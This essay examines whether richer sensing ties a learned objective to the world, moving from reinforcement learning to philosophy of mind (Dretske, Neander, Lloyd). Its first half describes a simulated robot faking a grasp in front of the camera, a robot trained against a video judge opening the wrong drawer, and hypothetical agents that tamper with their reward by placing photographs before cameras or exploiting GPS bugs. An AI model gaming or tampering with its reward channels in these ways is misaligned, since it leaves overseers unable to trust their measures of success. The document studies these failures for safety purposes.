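# Sensor richness and what a learned objective refers to

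## An agent that knows the world only through its sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers intend the score to track a condition in the world, such as a clean floor or an object in its proper place. But both the agent and the scoring program can detect that condition only through sensors, so a trained agent may end up pursuing either the condition itself or only the signals that usually accompany it.

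A channel is a route by which information about the world reaches the agent: a camera, a touch sensor, the result of a test. Sensor richness is the number, variety and independence of an agent's channels. It is hard to make many different instruments all indicate that a box is in a bin unless the box is there, so richer sensing might help tie an agent's goal to the world. Whether it does depends on which step between the world and the reward the goal refers to.

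### The grasping robot and its successors

OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements instead of hand-written scoring rules in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign scores that agreed with those choices, and the agent trained to raise its predicted score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a grasping task in which a simulated robot moved its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. A flat image carries little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball and a hand around a ball can look the same.

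OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth without a second camera or a touch sensor. The fake grasp then no longer earned a reward. But the fix doesn't show whether the robot's goal was now to hold the object or to produce a better picture of holding it, since both goals would probably have led to the same movements.

Models that score video increasingly do the judging that people did in that earlier case. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that detects success and failure from raw video feeds. These models also make mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot ends its attempt holding a toy monkey above a towel, without clearly putting it down, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier model in the same line, gives the attempt five points out of five.

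*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training a robot against a judge of this kind on the task of opening a cabinet's middle drawer. The judge was Robometer, a model that takes eight video frames and outputs a probability of success. Training raised the success rate, initially 17.2%, by 10.2 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead, initially 14.1%, by 10.9 points. The same training on the simulator's own record of the drawers raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

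The explanation is that most of the robot's failed attempts achieve little and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores higher. Training replaces low-scoring attempts with higher-scoring ones, so it produces more successes and also more wrong-drawer openings. Robometer still looked accurate overall, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was about 54%, little better than chance. In 2017 the image lacked information that the human judges needed. Here the frames show which drawer moved, and the error arises when a program turns them into a score. A second camera might well have helped the 2017 judges, but it is much less clear that it would help Robometer.

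### A box, a bin and the basic terms

Consider a robot arm that earns reward when a box is in a bin. At first, a single camera above the bin supplies all the evidence. Later, engineers put a scale under the bin and a touch sensor on its inner wall.

The robot's **policy** is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Its **reward** is the number it receives at each step, here 1 when the box appears to be in the bin and 0 otherwise. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this immediate reward with the **value function**, which represents performance in the long run. The value function estimates how much reward the robot will collect from its present situation onward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth about 0.86 now. Some agents also have a **world model**, which they have learned and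 use to predict how the environment will respond to their actions.

A standard formalism keeps the world and the agent's evidence about it apart. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the environment has a hidden state w, and the agent receives only an observation o = O(w, ε), where ε is random noise. Different states can produce the same observation, a problem known as perceptual aliasing: one image of a door may fit many places in a building. The agent therefore combines its observations over time into an internal state z, its running estimate of how things stand. Training then changes the policy's parameters θ by a rule of the form

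θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ, rₜ),

where a is the action and r the reward. The state of the world, w, does not appear on the right-hand side. It affects training only through its effects on z and r.

The **learned objective** is the outcome that a trained agent's behaviour serves to bring about, and it need not be the reward. Reward is an input to the training rule, which produces the agent's parameters. Those parameters may amount to a goal about the box, the camera image or the reward number, or they may amount to a set of habits with no single goal.

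### From the world to the training update

A causal chain connects the box to the change in the robot's parameters. Each link normally produces the next, but either can occur without the other.

| Link | In the box example | What could separate it from the link before |
|---|---|---|
| Distal state | The box lies in the bin | |
| Stimulus | Light from the bin reaches the lens | A photograph of the box hangs in front of the lens |
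| Sensor reading | The camera outputs an image | The camera freezes on an old frame |
| Judgement | A program classifies the image as "box in bin" | The program mistakes another object for the box |
| Reward register | A memory cell holds the number 1 | Another process overwrites the cell |
| Training update | The algorithm strengthens the behaviour that came before | A software fault feeds the algorithm the wrong number |

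The distal state is the condition out in the world, and everything from the sensor reading onward is a proximal signal. In ordinary training nobody hangs up photographs and nothing overwrites the memory. Let W, I and R each equal 1 or 0, according to whether the box is in the bin, the image shows it there and the register holds a 1. If every part works, W = I = R in every episode, and so for any policy the robot might follow,

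P(W = 1) = P(I = 1) = P(R = 1).

If one robot's behaviour aims at W and another's aims at I, but the robots are otherwise alike, they make the same movements and collect the same rewards, because the surest way to get the image is to put the box in the bin. The training rule therefore has no basis for preferring either robot. More training of the same kind does not help, because the robots also act the same way and earn the same rewards in each new episode.

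A signal outside the chain can serve as the goal just as well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". It supposes that a coding agent rewarded for passing tests has the goal of raising the reward number in the log files. Training never uses the log files, but it still strengthens the behaviour this goal leads to, as long as passing tests is the agent's best way to raise the logged number.

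In practice, sensor errors make some links predict the reward better than others. Suppose the camera misses the box in two of every hundred episodes in which the robot has placed it correctly. The state of the bin then predicts the reward in 98 of those episodes, and the image predicts it in all 100. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes the heuristic that, all else equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. By that heuristic, sensor errors favour goals about later links, such as the image. All else is seldom equal, because training is also biased towards goals that are simple to represent, and it is not obvious whether "the box is in the bin" is simpler for a given network than some pattern of pixels.

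Philosophers of mind met the same ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a theory of mental content has to explain why a thought is about what it is about. The distality problem is the question of why the thought is about a distant cause and not a nearer link in the same causal chain.

The chain is also physical, and an agent could in principle reach every part of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even an abstract score must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues add that a task specification may be stored in a computer's memory or a person's mind, and that an agent acting in the real world can potentially manipulate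 either. Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with how a system measures or computes it, without achieving the intended outcome.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting its code, from tampering with its input. In one of their hypothetical cases of input tampering, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. They also discuss a picture placed in front of a camera. The camera still works perfectly and an inspection would find no fault, since its image shows whatever is in front of the lens. Only the relation between the image and the feature that matters for the task has changed.

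### Number, variety and independence

Different ways of adding channels bring quite different benefits. The simplest is to add more sensors of the same kind. *RMTL* (2026) trains a simulated robot on scores that a vision-language model gives to camera images. The gripper or the cube it handles can block any one camera, so the system pools the scores from several views, which gives a smoother training signal than any single view. This adds channels without adding variety, because every channel is a camera and the same kind of model scores every view.

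Variety comes from instruments that respond to different physical effects of the same state. When the engineers put a scale under the bin, a photograph of the box still produces the right camera image, but it weighs too little to produce the right scale reading. A brick of the right weight produces the right reading but the wrong image. Two instruments of different kinds can therefore rule out substitutes that ten cameras would miss.

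Channels are independent to the extent that they fail separately. Suppose the camera and the scale both send their readings through one small computer, and the computer hangs and keeps repeating its last message. If the box was in the bin at that moment, both readings will still show it there after someone takes it out. One fault has made both readings wrong, even though the sensors are of different kinds. With two identical cameras on separate power supplies and computers, that fault would have affected only one of them, but the photograph would still have affected both if it were large enough to cover both lenses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that designers combine several rewards, either different physical implementations of one function or different proxies for one aim. It notes that the combination may be harder to exploit, but that some bad behaviours may still affect all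 the rewards in a correlated way.

### What the agent observes and what sets its reward

An agent acts on information from its observation channels, while a program or a person works out the agent's reward from information in its reward channels. The two sets of channels may be identical, overlap or have nothing in common, so "giving the robot more sensors" could mean adding to either set or both.

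Christiano and colleagues handled the two separately in their experiments. The usual scoring rules for their simulated robots penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. People watching a video cannot see torques, so the researchers dropped the penalty. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score because a learning system could otherwise have read the reward from the screen. The drawer experiments add a third set of measurements. The robot acts on its current observations and Robometer scores eight frames, while Luo and colleagues count successes from joint and contact data that the reward models never receive. Without these data, the wrong-drawer failures would have been hard to notice.

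If the robot can read the new scale but its reward still depends only on the camera, it can better estimate where the box is, but showing the camera a photograph still earns full reward. If the reward uses the scale but the robot cannot read it, the photograph no longer earns reward, and the robot has to learn by trial and error that its reward depends on more than the image.

Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent has a greater net incentive to tamper with its reward function's observations when its own observations are separate. If the agent and its reward function share observations, corrupting them also removes information the agent may need in order to act. With separate observations, a robot that steers by a wrist camera can hang a photograph in front of the overhead camera used by its reward function and go on working as well as before.

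### Three claims about richer sensing

"More sensors tie the agent to the world" can mean any of three things.

- **Representation:** richer sensing lets the agent represent the state of the world, such as the box being in the bin, as something distinct from any one signal.
- **Goal:** richer sensing makes the agent's learned objective concern that state.
- **Stability:** the objective goes on concerning that state when the agent is able to interfere with its sensors.

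Each claim presupposes the one before it, since a robot can hardly have a goal about the box if nothing in it represents the box. But the earlier claims do not imply the later ones.

An agent's knowledge of the world does not determine its goal, because accurate knowledge is useful for any goal. A robot with a camera, a scale and a touch sensor may have an excellent estimate of where the box is and still have the camera image as its goal. It would need to know where the camera points to fake that image. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes this argument using an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what will happen and one that assigns reward to the predictions. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a better prediction model makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. The paper also describes an experiment by Langosco and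 colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys went along with reward. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent skilfully went on collecting keys it had no use for, even though the boxes were not hidden from it.

A goal about the box may not last, either. Suppose the robot learned such a goal in a workshop where it could not reach the cameras, and its engineers then move it to one where it can and continue training. The arm accidentally knocks a photograph into the camera's view, and the register records a 1. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that movement, just as it would after a real delivery. Enough such episodes can give the robot a goal about the image, which may exist alongside the goal about the box or replace it. A better scoring rule does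 not prevent this because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* observes, strategies that act directly on the feedback mechanism can earn high reward under any reward function.

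## Why a second way of detecting something can fix what a state is about

A robot can have a goal about a box only if something inside it represents the box itself, not just an image of the box. Philosophers of mind have long argued over what makes an internal state represent an object in this way, mostly using simple creatures such as toads and bacteria as examples. Fred Dretske proposed that the answer depends on how many ways a creature can detect the same thing.

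### From causes to functions

The simplest theory of what an internal state is about, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, says that a type of state is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause a certain state in a person's brain, so that state is about cows. Nobody accepts this theory, but later theories have to solve the problems it raises. A cow affects the brain only through reflected light, a cow-shaped pattern on the retina and activity in the optic nerve, and each of these also reliably causes the state. This creates the distality problem, which Garson puts as a question in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*: why doesn't the state mean that there is a cow-shaped pattern on the retina?

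The crude theory also makes error impossible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so under the crude theory that state is about cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake. The disjunction problem is the question of why a state is about one thing rather than a disjunction of everything that can trigger it.

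Could statistics pick out the right cause? Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined theories that rely on nothing but causes and probabilities. Their example is an internal state that dogs trigger and that foxes seen from far off trigger too. Let M be the occurrence of the state, F the presence of a dog, G the presence of a distant fox and S the retinal pattern that a dog causes. One theory is that the state is about whichever condition is most probable given M. It fails on disjunction, because "dog or fox" can never be less probable than "dog":

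P(F or G | M) ≥ P(F | M).

Another theory is that the state is about whichever condition makes M most probable. This one can favour "dog" over "dog or fox", provided that dogs trigger the state more dependably than foxes do. But it fails on distality. The dog affects the state only through the retina, so

P(M | F) = P(S | F) P(M | S) + P(no S | F) P(M | no S).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(M | S) and the smaller P(M | no S), so it can't exceed P(M | S). The dog can therefore at most equal the retinal pattern on this measure. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some handled the disjunction problem and others handled the distality problem, but none handled both.

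Teleosemantics adds history to the causes and probabilities. On these theories, what a state is about depends on the function that selection or training gave it. The function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping is what helped our ancestors survive. A failing heart still has that function even when it can't pump. Likewise, a state with the function of indicating cats can occur when no cat is there, and it is then in error.

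Karen Neander developed one such theory around the toad. When a worm moves past, a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain, the T5(2) cells, becomes active, and the toad usually tries to catch the worm. Neander holds that this activity is, roughly, about worms because a mechanism in the toad has the function of producing it in response to worms. The cells also respond to a strip of cardboard of the right shape moving along its long axis, but not to food without those features. So on her exact account, the cells represent something small and elongated that moves in that way. Other philosophers hold that they represent a worm, or food. Neander and these philosophers disagree about which property of the worm the toad represents, but they all assume that the toad represents the worm and not its own retina.

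Function alone does not fix what a state is about. The toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, and the toad's ancestors that did the first also did the second. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar quotes Neander accepting that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favoured the system for doing both.

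### One detector, then two

In Dretske's theory, a state indicates a condition if, in suitable background circumstances, the condition always holds when the state occurs. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske tried to work out when a state has the function of indicating something distant.

Dretske began with a creature that has only one detector. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can draw them up into that water, where they die. This is a mistake if the state of the magnetosomes is about the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if it is about the direction of the local magnetic field. The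 magnetosomes guided earlier bacteria to safe water by tracking the local field, so their history seems to support both descriptions. Dretske concluded that there is no principled way to choose between them, and that such creatures have no "clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

That conclusion is open to doubt. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, points out that if the local field had not been correlated with safe water, there would be no reason to expect the mechanism to have evolved. Safe water therefore helps explain the mechanism's evolution in a way that the field alone does not. Dretske's answer was to separate what a sensor achieves from how it achieves it. A fruit fly's light detector gets it to humid places because dark places tend to be humid, so the fly doesn't need a humidity detector. Dretske thought the bacterium similarly reaches safe water with a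 sensor whose job is to indicate the magnetic field.

Garson's example of a creature with two detectors is a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Let F be the presence of the snake, S₁ the visual stimulus, S₂ the sound, and M an internal state that makes the rat flee. Dretske's reasoning then runs as follows.

1. M belongs to a system that has the function of enabling the rat to detect F.
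2. S₁ can produce M without S₂, and S₂ can produce M without S₁.
3. So M can occur when S₁ is absent, and it can occur when S₂ is absent.
4. M therefore indicates neither S₁ nor S₂.
5. In normal circumstances the snake is there in both cases, so M can still indicate F.

The two ways of detecting something can belong to the same sense. Dretske allowed that one sense might use several signs of the same thing, such as a snake's outline and the way it moves.

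The second premise requires each route to be enough by itself, and many systems do not combine their channels that way. Suppose the robot arm enters its "box in bin" state only when the camera and the scale agree. Whenever the state occurs, the right image and the right weight are both present, so the state indicates each of them as well as the box, and step 3 fails. If either reading is enough, the argument works, but then a photograph or a brick alone can also produce the state when there is no box. An engineer who wants a robot that is hard to fool will usually require both readings to agree, and Dretske's argument does not apply to that arrangement.

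Another reply accepts every step of the argument. M indicates neither S₁ nor S₂, but it does indicate "S₁ or S₂", because one or the other is present whenever M occurs. This disjunction fits M better than the snake does, since a recording of a rattle produces M, and "S₁ or S₂" is then true although there is no snake. Adding a third route only changes the candidate to "S₁ or S₂ or S₃", so more channels don't remove the disjunction problem, which here arises within a solution to the distality problem. Dretske thought the argument needed a further step, though Dan Lloyd later built a theory on multiple channels without it.

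### Learning new cues

Dretske then added learning. The rat may come to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, and the smell then produces M as well. Almost any stimulus could come to trigger M in this way. At any one time a definite set of stimuli can trigger M, but the set changes over the rat's life, so M doesn't indicate any particular set throughout. The snake stays the same, since each new stimulus joins the set by being a sign of it. Dretske concluded that if M indicates one constant thing, it must be the snake.

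Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that the rat stops learning when it dies, so one can then write out the complete disjunction of stimuli that M ever came to indicate. He suggested that Dretske might appeal to all the cues the rat could have learned, but was not sure this would work.

Slater raises a related difficulty about what it means for M to have no constant list. A creature might be able to learn new cues but only ever meet S₁. If "not constant" means that the list could have changed, the creature's list qualifies, but it is hard to see why an unused ability should stop M from having the function of indicating S₁. If it means that the list has changed, the creature's list is constant, and its ability to learn has made no difference. So neither reading shows that the mere ability to learn rules out the stimuli, which is what Dretske needs.

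Real learners also pick up false cues. Slater gives examples of animals that become averse to a harmless food because it tasted unfamiliar, attack whatever turns up after a painful episode, or keep avoiding something long after the danger has gone. If M comes to respond to enough such cues, it no longer indicates the snake either. Dretske defined learning so that every new cue really is a sign of F, which guarantees that M still indicates the snake. But that definition describes a perfect learner, and he needed the argument to apply to actual animals.

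Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, adopts two of Fodor's objections to Dretske's account, on which a state acquires its meaning during a learning period and can be in error only afterwards. The first is that any line between the two periods is arbitrary. The second is that the account gives no meaning to states an animal is born with. Dretske accepted this consequence and told Dennett that he did not think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. Dennett adds that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state a definite meaning within one lifetime, selection should be able to do the same over the lifetime of a species.

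More fundamentally, Dennett rejects the search for a single correct answer about what a state means. He describes a vending machine built to accept US quarters that someone ships to Panama, where standard machines can't tell a quarter from the local quarter-balboa. If the new owners chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, its "accept" state now means that a balboa is present, and accepting a quarter is an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Most of his opponents would agree about the machine but insist that a human mind is different. Dennett thinks the same is true of minds, and that where the history of selection leaves two readings open, no further fact determines which is correct.

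The objection about innate states has probably been the most influential. Neander also criticised Dretske's solution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a learning requirement seems to rule out representation by innate sensory systems, such as the toad's. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content at all, only for it to have the kind of content that explains behaviour. That left the distality problem unsolved for innate senses.

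Garson tries to rescue the argument by focusing on the mechanism that all kangaroo rats share. In teleosemantics, function determines content, and this mechanism's function is to produce M in response to whatever stimuli the learning process recruits. No mechanism shared by all the rats has the function of producing M in response to one particular list of stimuli. So M is never about a list of stimuli, not even for one rat at one moment. Garson thinks Dretske was wrong to speak as though the current list were a temporary content alongside the permanent one.

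This is an improvement. Death ends the list of cues an animal learns but doesn't change what the mechanism was for, and a sheltered animal inherits the same mechanism as relatives with more experience. False cues are also less troubling, since a rat that flees from a harmless smell has a learning mechanism that has failed on this occasion, as a heart may fail. But "whatever stimuli the learning process recruits" still describes stimuli. To connect it to snakes, we have to add that the process has the function of recruiting signs of snakes, and a general learning process also recruits signs of food and water. M's effect seems to tie it to snakes in particular, since M makes the rat flee, and fleeing helped only when there was a snake. Once the argument relies on that benefit, it is unclear how much the many routes still contribute.

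### Constancy mechanisms

Another way to close the gap, which doesn't require learning, is through a constancy mechanism, a perceptual process that gives the same output for the same object across very different stimulation. A tennis ball flying towards you seems to stay the same size, although its image on your retina grows. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes a 1981 passage in which Dretske appeals to such mechanisms. He argues that the experience carries information about the object and not about the retina, because the experience stays the same while the stimulation varies.

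Tyler Burge made constancy the centre of a theory of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that any single retinal image could have come from many different objects. A square table seen from a chair gives the same image as some table of another shape seen from elsewhere. The visual system uses automatic processes to settle on one, discounting unlikely causes such as tables that change shape as you walk around them. Burge holds that a sensory state represents the world if and only if it comes from a mechanism of this kind. He denies that biological function is enough for representation, because a fast but inaccurate sense can serve an animal well.

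*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) combines perceptual constancy with Neander's theory. The toad's T5(2) cells respond to an object one centimetre high both when it is far away and its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field, and when it is close and its image covers 32 degrees. The object is present each time the cells respond, but no single retinal pattern is, so the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object. The toad does not learn this response, and it uses only vision.

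The disjunction reply works here too, since one could say that the cells represent "this pattern or that pattern", listing every pattern that sets them off. Schulte therefore added a naturalness condition, that a perceptual state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes. This favors small elongated objects, which are a single kind of thing, over the retinal patterns, which have little in common except their effect on the cells. When several causes are equally natural, Schulte's immediacy condition selects the nearest.

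Balthazar points out a limit on this solution. Suppose a species had a visual system that could cope with changes in lighting, but its ancestors all lived under the same unchanging light. Each object would always have produced the same pattern on the retina, so the pattern was present on every occasion that helped the system to spread. Because the ability to cope with changes in lighting was never used, the state could equally well be about the pattern or the object. Constancy helps only if the stimulation varied while the system was acquiring its function.

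Garson has three objections to Schulte's theory. The first is that Schulte's reason for favouring the object is the same as Dretske's, and it gives no ground for leaving out cases that involve more than one sense. The usual examples of constancy all lie within one sense, but Dretske's argument covers any mechanism that turns many different inputs into one state, including a state that sight, sound or touch could produce. The second objection is that the naturalness condition gives the right answer only because Schulte stipulates it, while Dretske could point to the fact that certain animals learn new cues. The third is that the immediacy condition settles which property of an object a state represents, which is a different problem from the distality problem.

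In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte defends his original proposal, argues that Garson's criticisms fail, and discusses Garson's Dretskean alternative. On the first complaint, the two may want different things from a theory. Garson considers the reply that Schulte set out to explain only sensory perception, and says the disagreement might then come down to how much one values a general theory. The second complaint seems to me to raise a problem for both sides, because naturalness is a stipulation but, unlike learning, it applies to newborn animals.

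Colour raises a further difficulty for Schulte. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of the light falling on the surface, the proportion that the surface reflects, and the proportion that the air or glass in between lets through. A white sheet that reflects 80% of 10 units of light sends out 8 units, and so does a grey sheet that reflects 20% of 40 units. The visual system has to separate these factors, and colour constancy is the result when it partly succeeds. Balthazar argues from how this process works that some stimulation at the eye accompanies the constant response every time, so the object is not the only cause that is always present. Naturalness would then have to decide between the object and the stimulation, and Balthazar argues that the chemistry of colour prevents it from doing so. The naturalness condition can favour the object only if the object's colour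 is less varied in its physical makeup than the stimulation it causes.

Adams and Maher doubt that constancy is enough for representation. They argue that if a simple sensory response does not represent anything, neither does one that stays steady across more varied input, because the difference between the two is too small to make the second a representation.

### Distal content with a single channel

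Neander had a solution that needs neither constancy nor a second route. A worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. When two candidates for the content are related in this one-way manner, Neander chooses the one that the other carries information about. This moves the content outward along the causal chain, from the retina to the worm.

Schulte objects that Neander's rule moves the content too far. In his example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, and the toad's visual system plausibly has the function of responding to potassium-rich prey. By Neander's rule, the toad's state then represents potassium. Neander holds that perception represents visible surface features, so she would have to change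 the rule or accept hidden contents. Under Schulte's immediacy condition, the state represents red. Garson thinks that Neander and her followers should take the case seriously, but denies that it is a version of the distality problem, because everyone agrees that the toad represents the insect and they disagree only about which of the insect's properties it represents.

Ruth Millikan looked instead at whatever uses the state. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and the snapping has helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state is therefore about food rather than retinal images, even though the frog has only its eyes to go by. The state does not have to be reliable, as long as it has coincided with food often enough for frogs to benefit. By the same reasoning, the bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death has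 made a mistake, because its swimming was useful only when it led to oxygen-free water.

If this is right, distal content depends on what makes the resulting behaviour succeed, not on the number of channels. But the Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether the theory excludes the nearer causes. A frog can catch food only if light from the food forms an image on its retina, so the image was also among the conditions under which snapping succeeded. The theory may also pick out something too distant. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy the state, and every morning they climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state is about the absence of snorf, yet a kimu would walk into a crowd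 of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and holds that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it.

### Fixed sensors and new cues

Suppose the robot arm has a camera, a scale and a touch sensor, and its engineers freeze its parameters when training ends. The set of input patterns that trigger its "box in bin" state is then permanently fixed. Loewer's objection applies to this robot as soon as it is deployed, because Dretske's original argument gives no reason to say that the state is about the box rather than the set of patterns.

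If the robot keeps learning, its list of cues can grow even if its sensors stay the same. It might discover that a box in the bin casts a certain shadow across the rim. If the engineers add a microphone, it might also learn the thud of a landing box. Dretske's argument depends on this ability to learn new cues, and extra sensors help by widening the range of cues available to the robot. Varied training can help for a different reason, which Balthazar's sheltered species illustrates. A robot that has only seen the bin from one angle and in one light has never seen the image change while the box stayed the same.

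In Garson's version, the content depends on the function of the mechanism that recruits the cues. In the robot, that mechanism is the training algorithm, which strengthens responses to whatever accompanies reward. If the reward depends only on the camera above the bin, the thud becomes a cue because it accompanies an image that the scoring program accepts. If someone regularly held a photograph in front of the lens during training, the photograph's rustle could become a cue just as easily. A rattlesnake bites a rat no matter which sign of the snake the rat missed, so over generations the rat's cues must stay somewhat connected to snakes. The robot's cues only have to stay connected to the image, unless its reward also depends on the box in some other way.

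## Whether several channels are enough

Dretske's argument doesn't cover a robot that waits for its camera and its scale to agree. Dan Lloyd built a theory around devices of that kind. In *Mental representation from the bottom up* (1987), he proposed that a device represents something when it changes state because it receives information from a single source over several channels, and that the changed state is about that source. His book *Simple Minds* (1989) develops the idea into three conditions. None of them requires learning, so a newborn animal can meet them, and the theory avoids one of the main objections to Dretske's.

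### Lloyd's three conditions

Lloyd starts from conditional probability. An internal event r can represent an outside event o only if r makes a difference to how probable o is, so that P(o | r) ≠ P(o). Far too many things correlate for this to be enough. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, sets out the conditions that Lloyd adds:

1. **Multiple channels:** r depends on at least two upstream events happening together. An and-gate, which gives an output only when all its inputs are on, has this property.
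2. **Convergence:** there are single events in the world on which all those upstream events depend. Whichever of these is most probable given r is what r represents, and a tie makes r ambiguous.
3. **Uptake:** r can cause either another representation or a noticeable piece of behaviour. Otherwise it would explain nothing about what the creature does.

The first condition must require more than a correlation with two events. Otherwise every single-channel device would qualify, because if r correlates with the firing of one detector, it also correlates with "the detector fired and a coin landed heads". Aizawa therefore takes Lloyd to mean that r occurs only when both inputs do.

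The second condition relies on a distinction between natural events, whose parts belong together, and artificial ones, whose parts someone has only listed together. Reproduction is a natural event made up of fertilisation, gestation and birth, while giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank together make an artificial one.

Lloyd's example is an imaginary creature called Squint, which lives on a flat surface and has to move towards light to survive. The fields of view of its two light detectors cross in a region O, some way in front of it. Both detectors feed an and-gate. When both fire, the gate produces r and Squint moves forward.

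A lamp in O sets off both detectors. Two lamps outside O, one in each field, do the same, but Lloyd counts them as two events. They are also less likely. If each region independently contains a lamp 5% of the time, O contains one 5% of the time, but two given regions outside O both contain one only 0.25% of the time. So r represents a lamp in O, and Squint makes a mistake when two lamps elsewhere set off both detectors.

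Lloyd also tells a story in which Squint evolved from ancestors with a single detector that sometimes fired in the dark. If a detector does this 1% of the time, two independent ones do it together only 0.01% of the time, so the second detector prevents most false starts.

### What the second detector contributes

Aizawa's first objection uses a row of dominoes. When domino O falls, it knocks over T₁ and T₂, and domino R falls only if both do. R then topples a line of more dominoes, the last of which starts a motor that moves the whole box. This arrangement meets all three conditions, but R's fall doesn't seem to be about O's fall in any richer sense than any domino's fall is about the fall of the one before it.

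Lloyd could reply that the dominoes do represent something, but representation would then be too common to tell us much about minds. The objection rests on more than intuition, because Squint's circuit has the same causal structure as the dominoes. Anyone who thinks that only Squint represents must be relying on some other difference, probably that Squint needs light and is harmed by its mistakes, while a box of dominoes isn't harmed by moving at the wrong moment.

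The second objection concerns reliability. Suppose Squint loses a detector and a surgeon can perform only one of two operations. The first splits the remaining channel into two noisier ones. If the original misfired 1% of the time and each half misfires 12% of the time, the halves misfire together about 1.4% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Squint now has two channels but is less reliable than before. The second operation improves the remaining channel, so Squint becomes more reliable but still has only one. Lloyd's first condition favours the first operation, but his evolutionary story favours the second.

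This objection weakens Lloyd's reason for the condition more than the condition itself, since he could keep the condition without appealing to reliability. But Aizawa also asks why the number of channels should matter. Someone who hears with only one ear can follow a conversation or describe a trumpet solo. One could count the many neurons leading from the ear as separate channels, but they converge on the vibration of the eardrum, so Lloyd's second condition would imply that the person is thinking about the eardrum rather than the trumpet.

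Aizawa's next case gives Squint two detectors with the same field of view. Lloyd holds that a Squint with one detector represents nothing, because r would be equally good evidence of a lamp anywhere in that detector's field. Adding the second detector makes Squint meet the three conditions, but r is still no better evidence of where the lamp is. This objection succeeds. The original Squint could locate a lamp because its detectors' fields crossed, and the conditions don't require that. Lloyd could add that requirement, but then the detectors would have to differ, and having several would not be enough. A duplicate detector still helps protect against random misfires.

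### The light on its way to the detectors

The most serious objection applies even when the fields cross. Under Lloyd's second condition, r represents the most probable of the candidate events, which he assumed would be the lamp. Aizawa points out that the lamp can set off the detectors only if its light travels to them, so the light's travel fits the condition better.

Suppose that r occurs 1,000 times. In 900 cases there is a lamp in O. In 60 cases a shiny pebble in O reflects light from a lamp somewhere else, and in the other 40 there are two lamps close to Squint, one in each field. Then

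P(lamp in O | r) = 900/1,000 = 0.90

P(light travels from O to both detectors | r) = 960/1,000 = 0.96.

Under Lloyd's rule, r represents the light rather than the lamp, so Squint makes no mistake when it heads for the pebble. Without the pebble, the two probabilities would be equal and r would be ambiguous. r could represent the lamp only if the lamp often shone in O with its light blocked while both detectors misfired, and independent detectors seldom misfire together.

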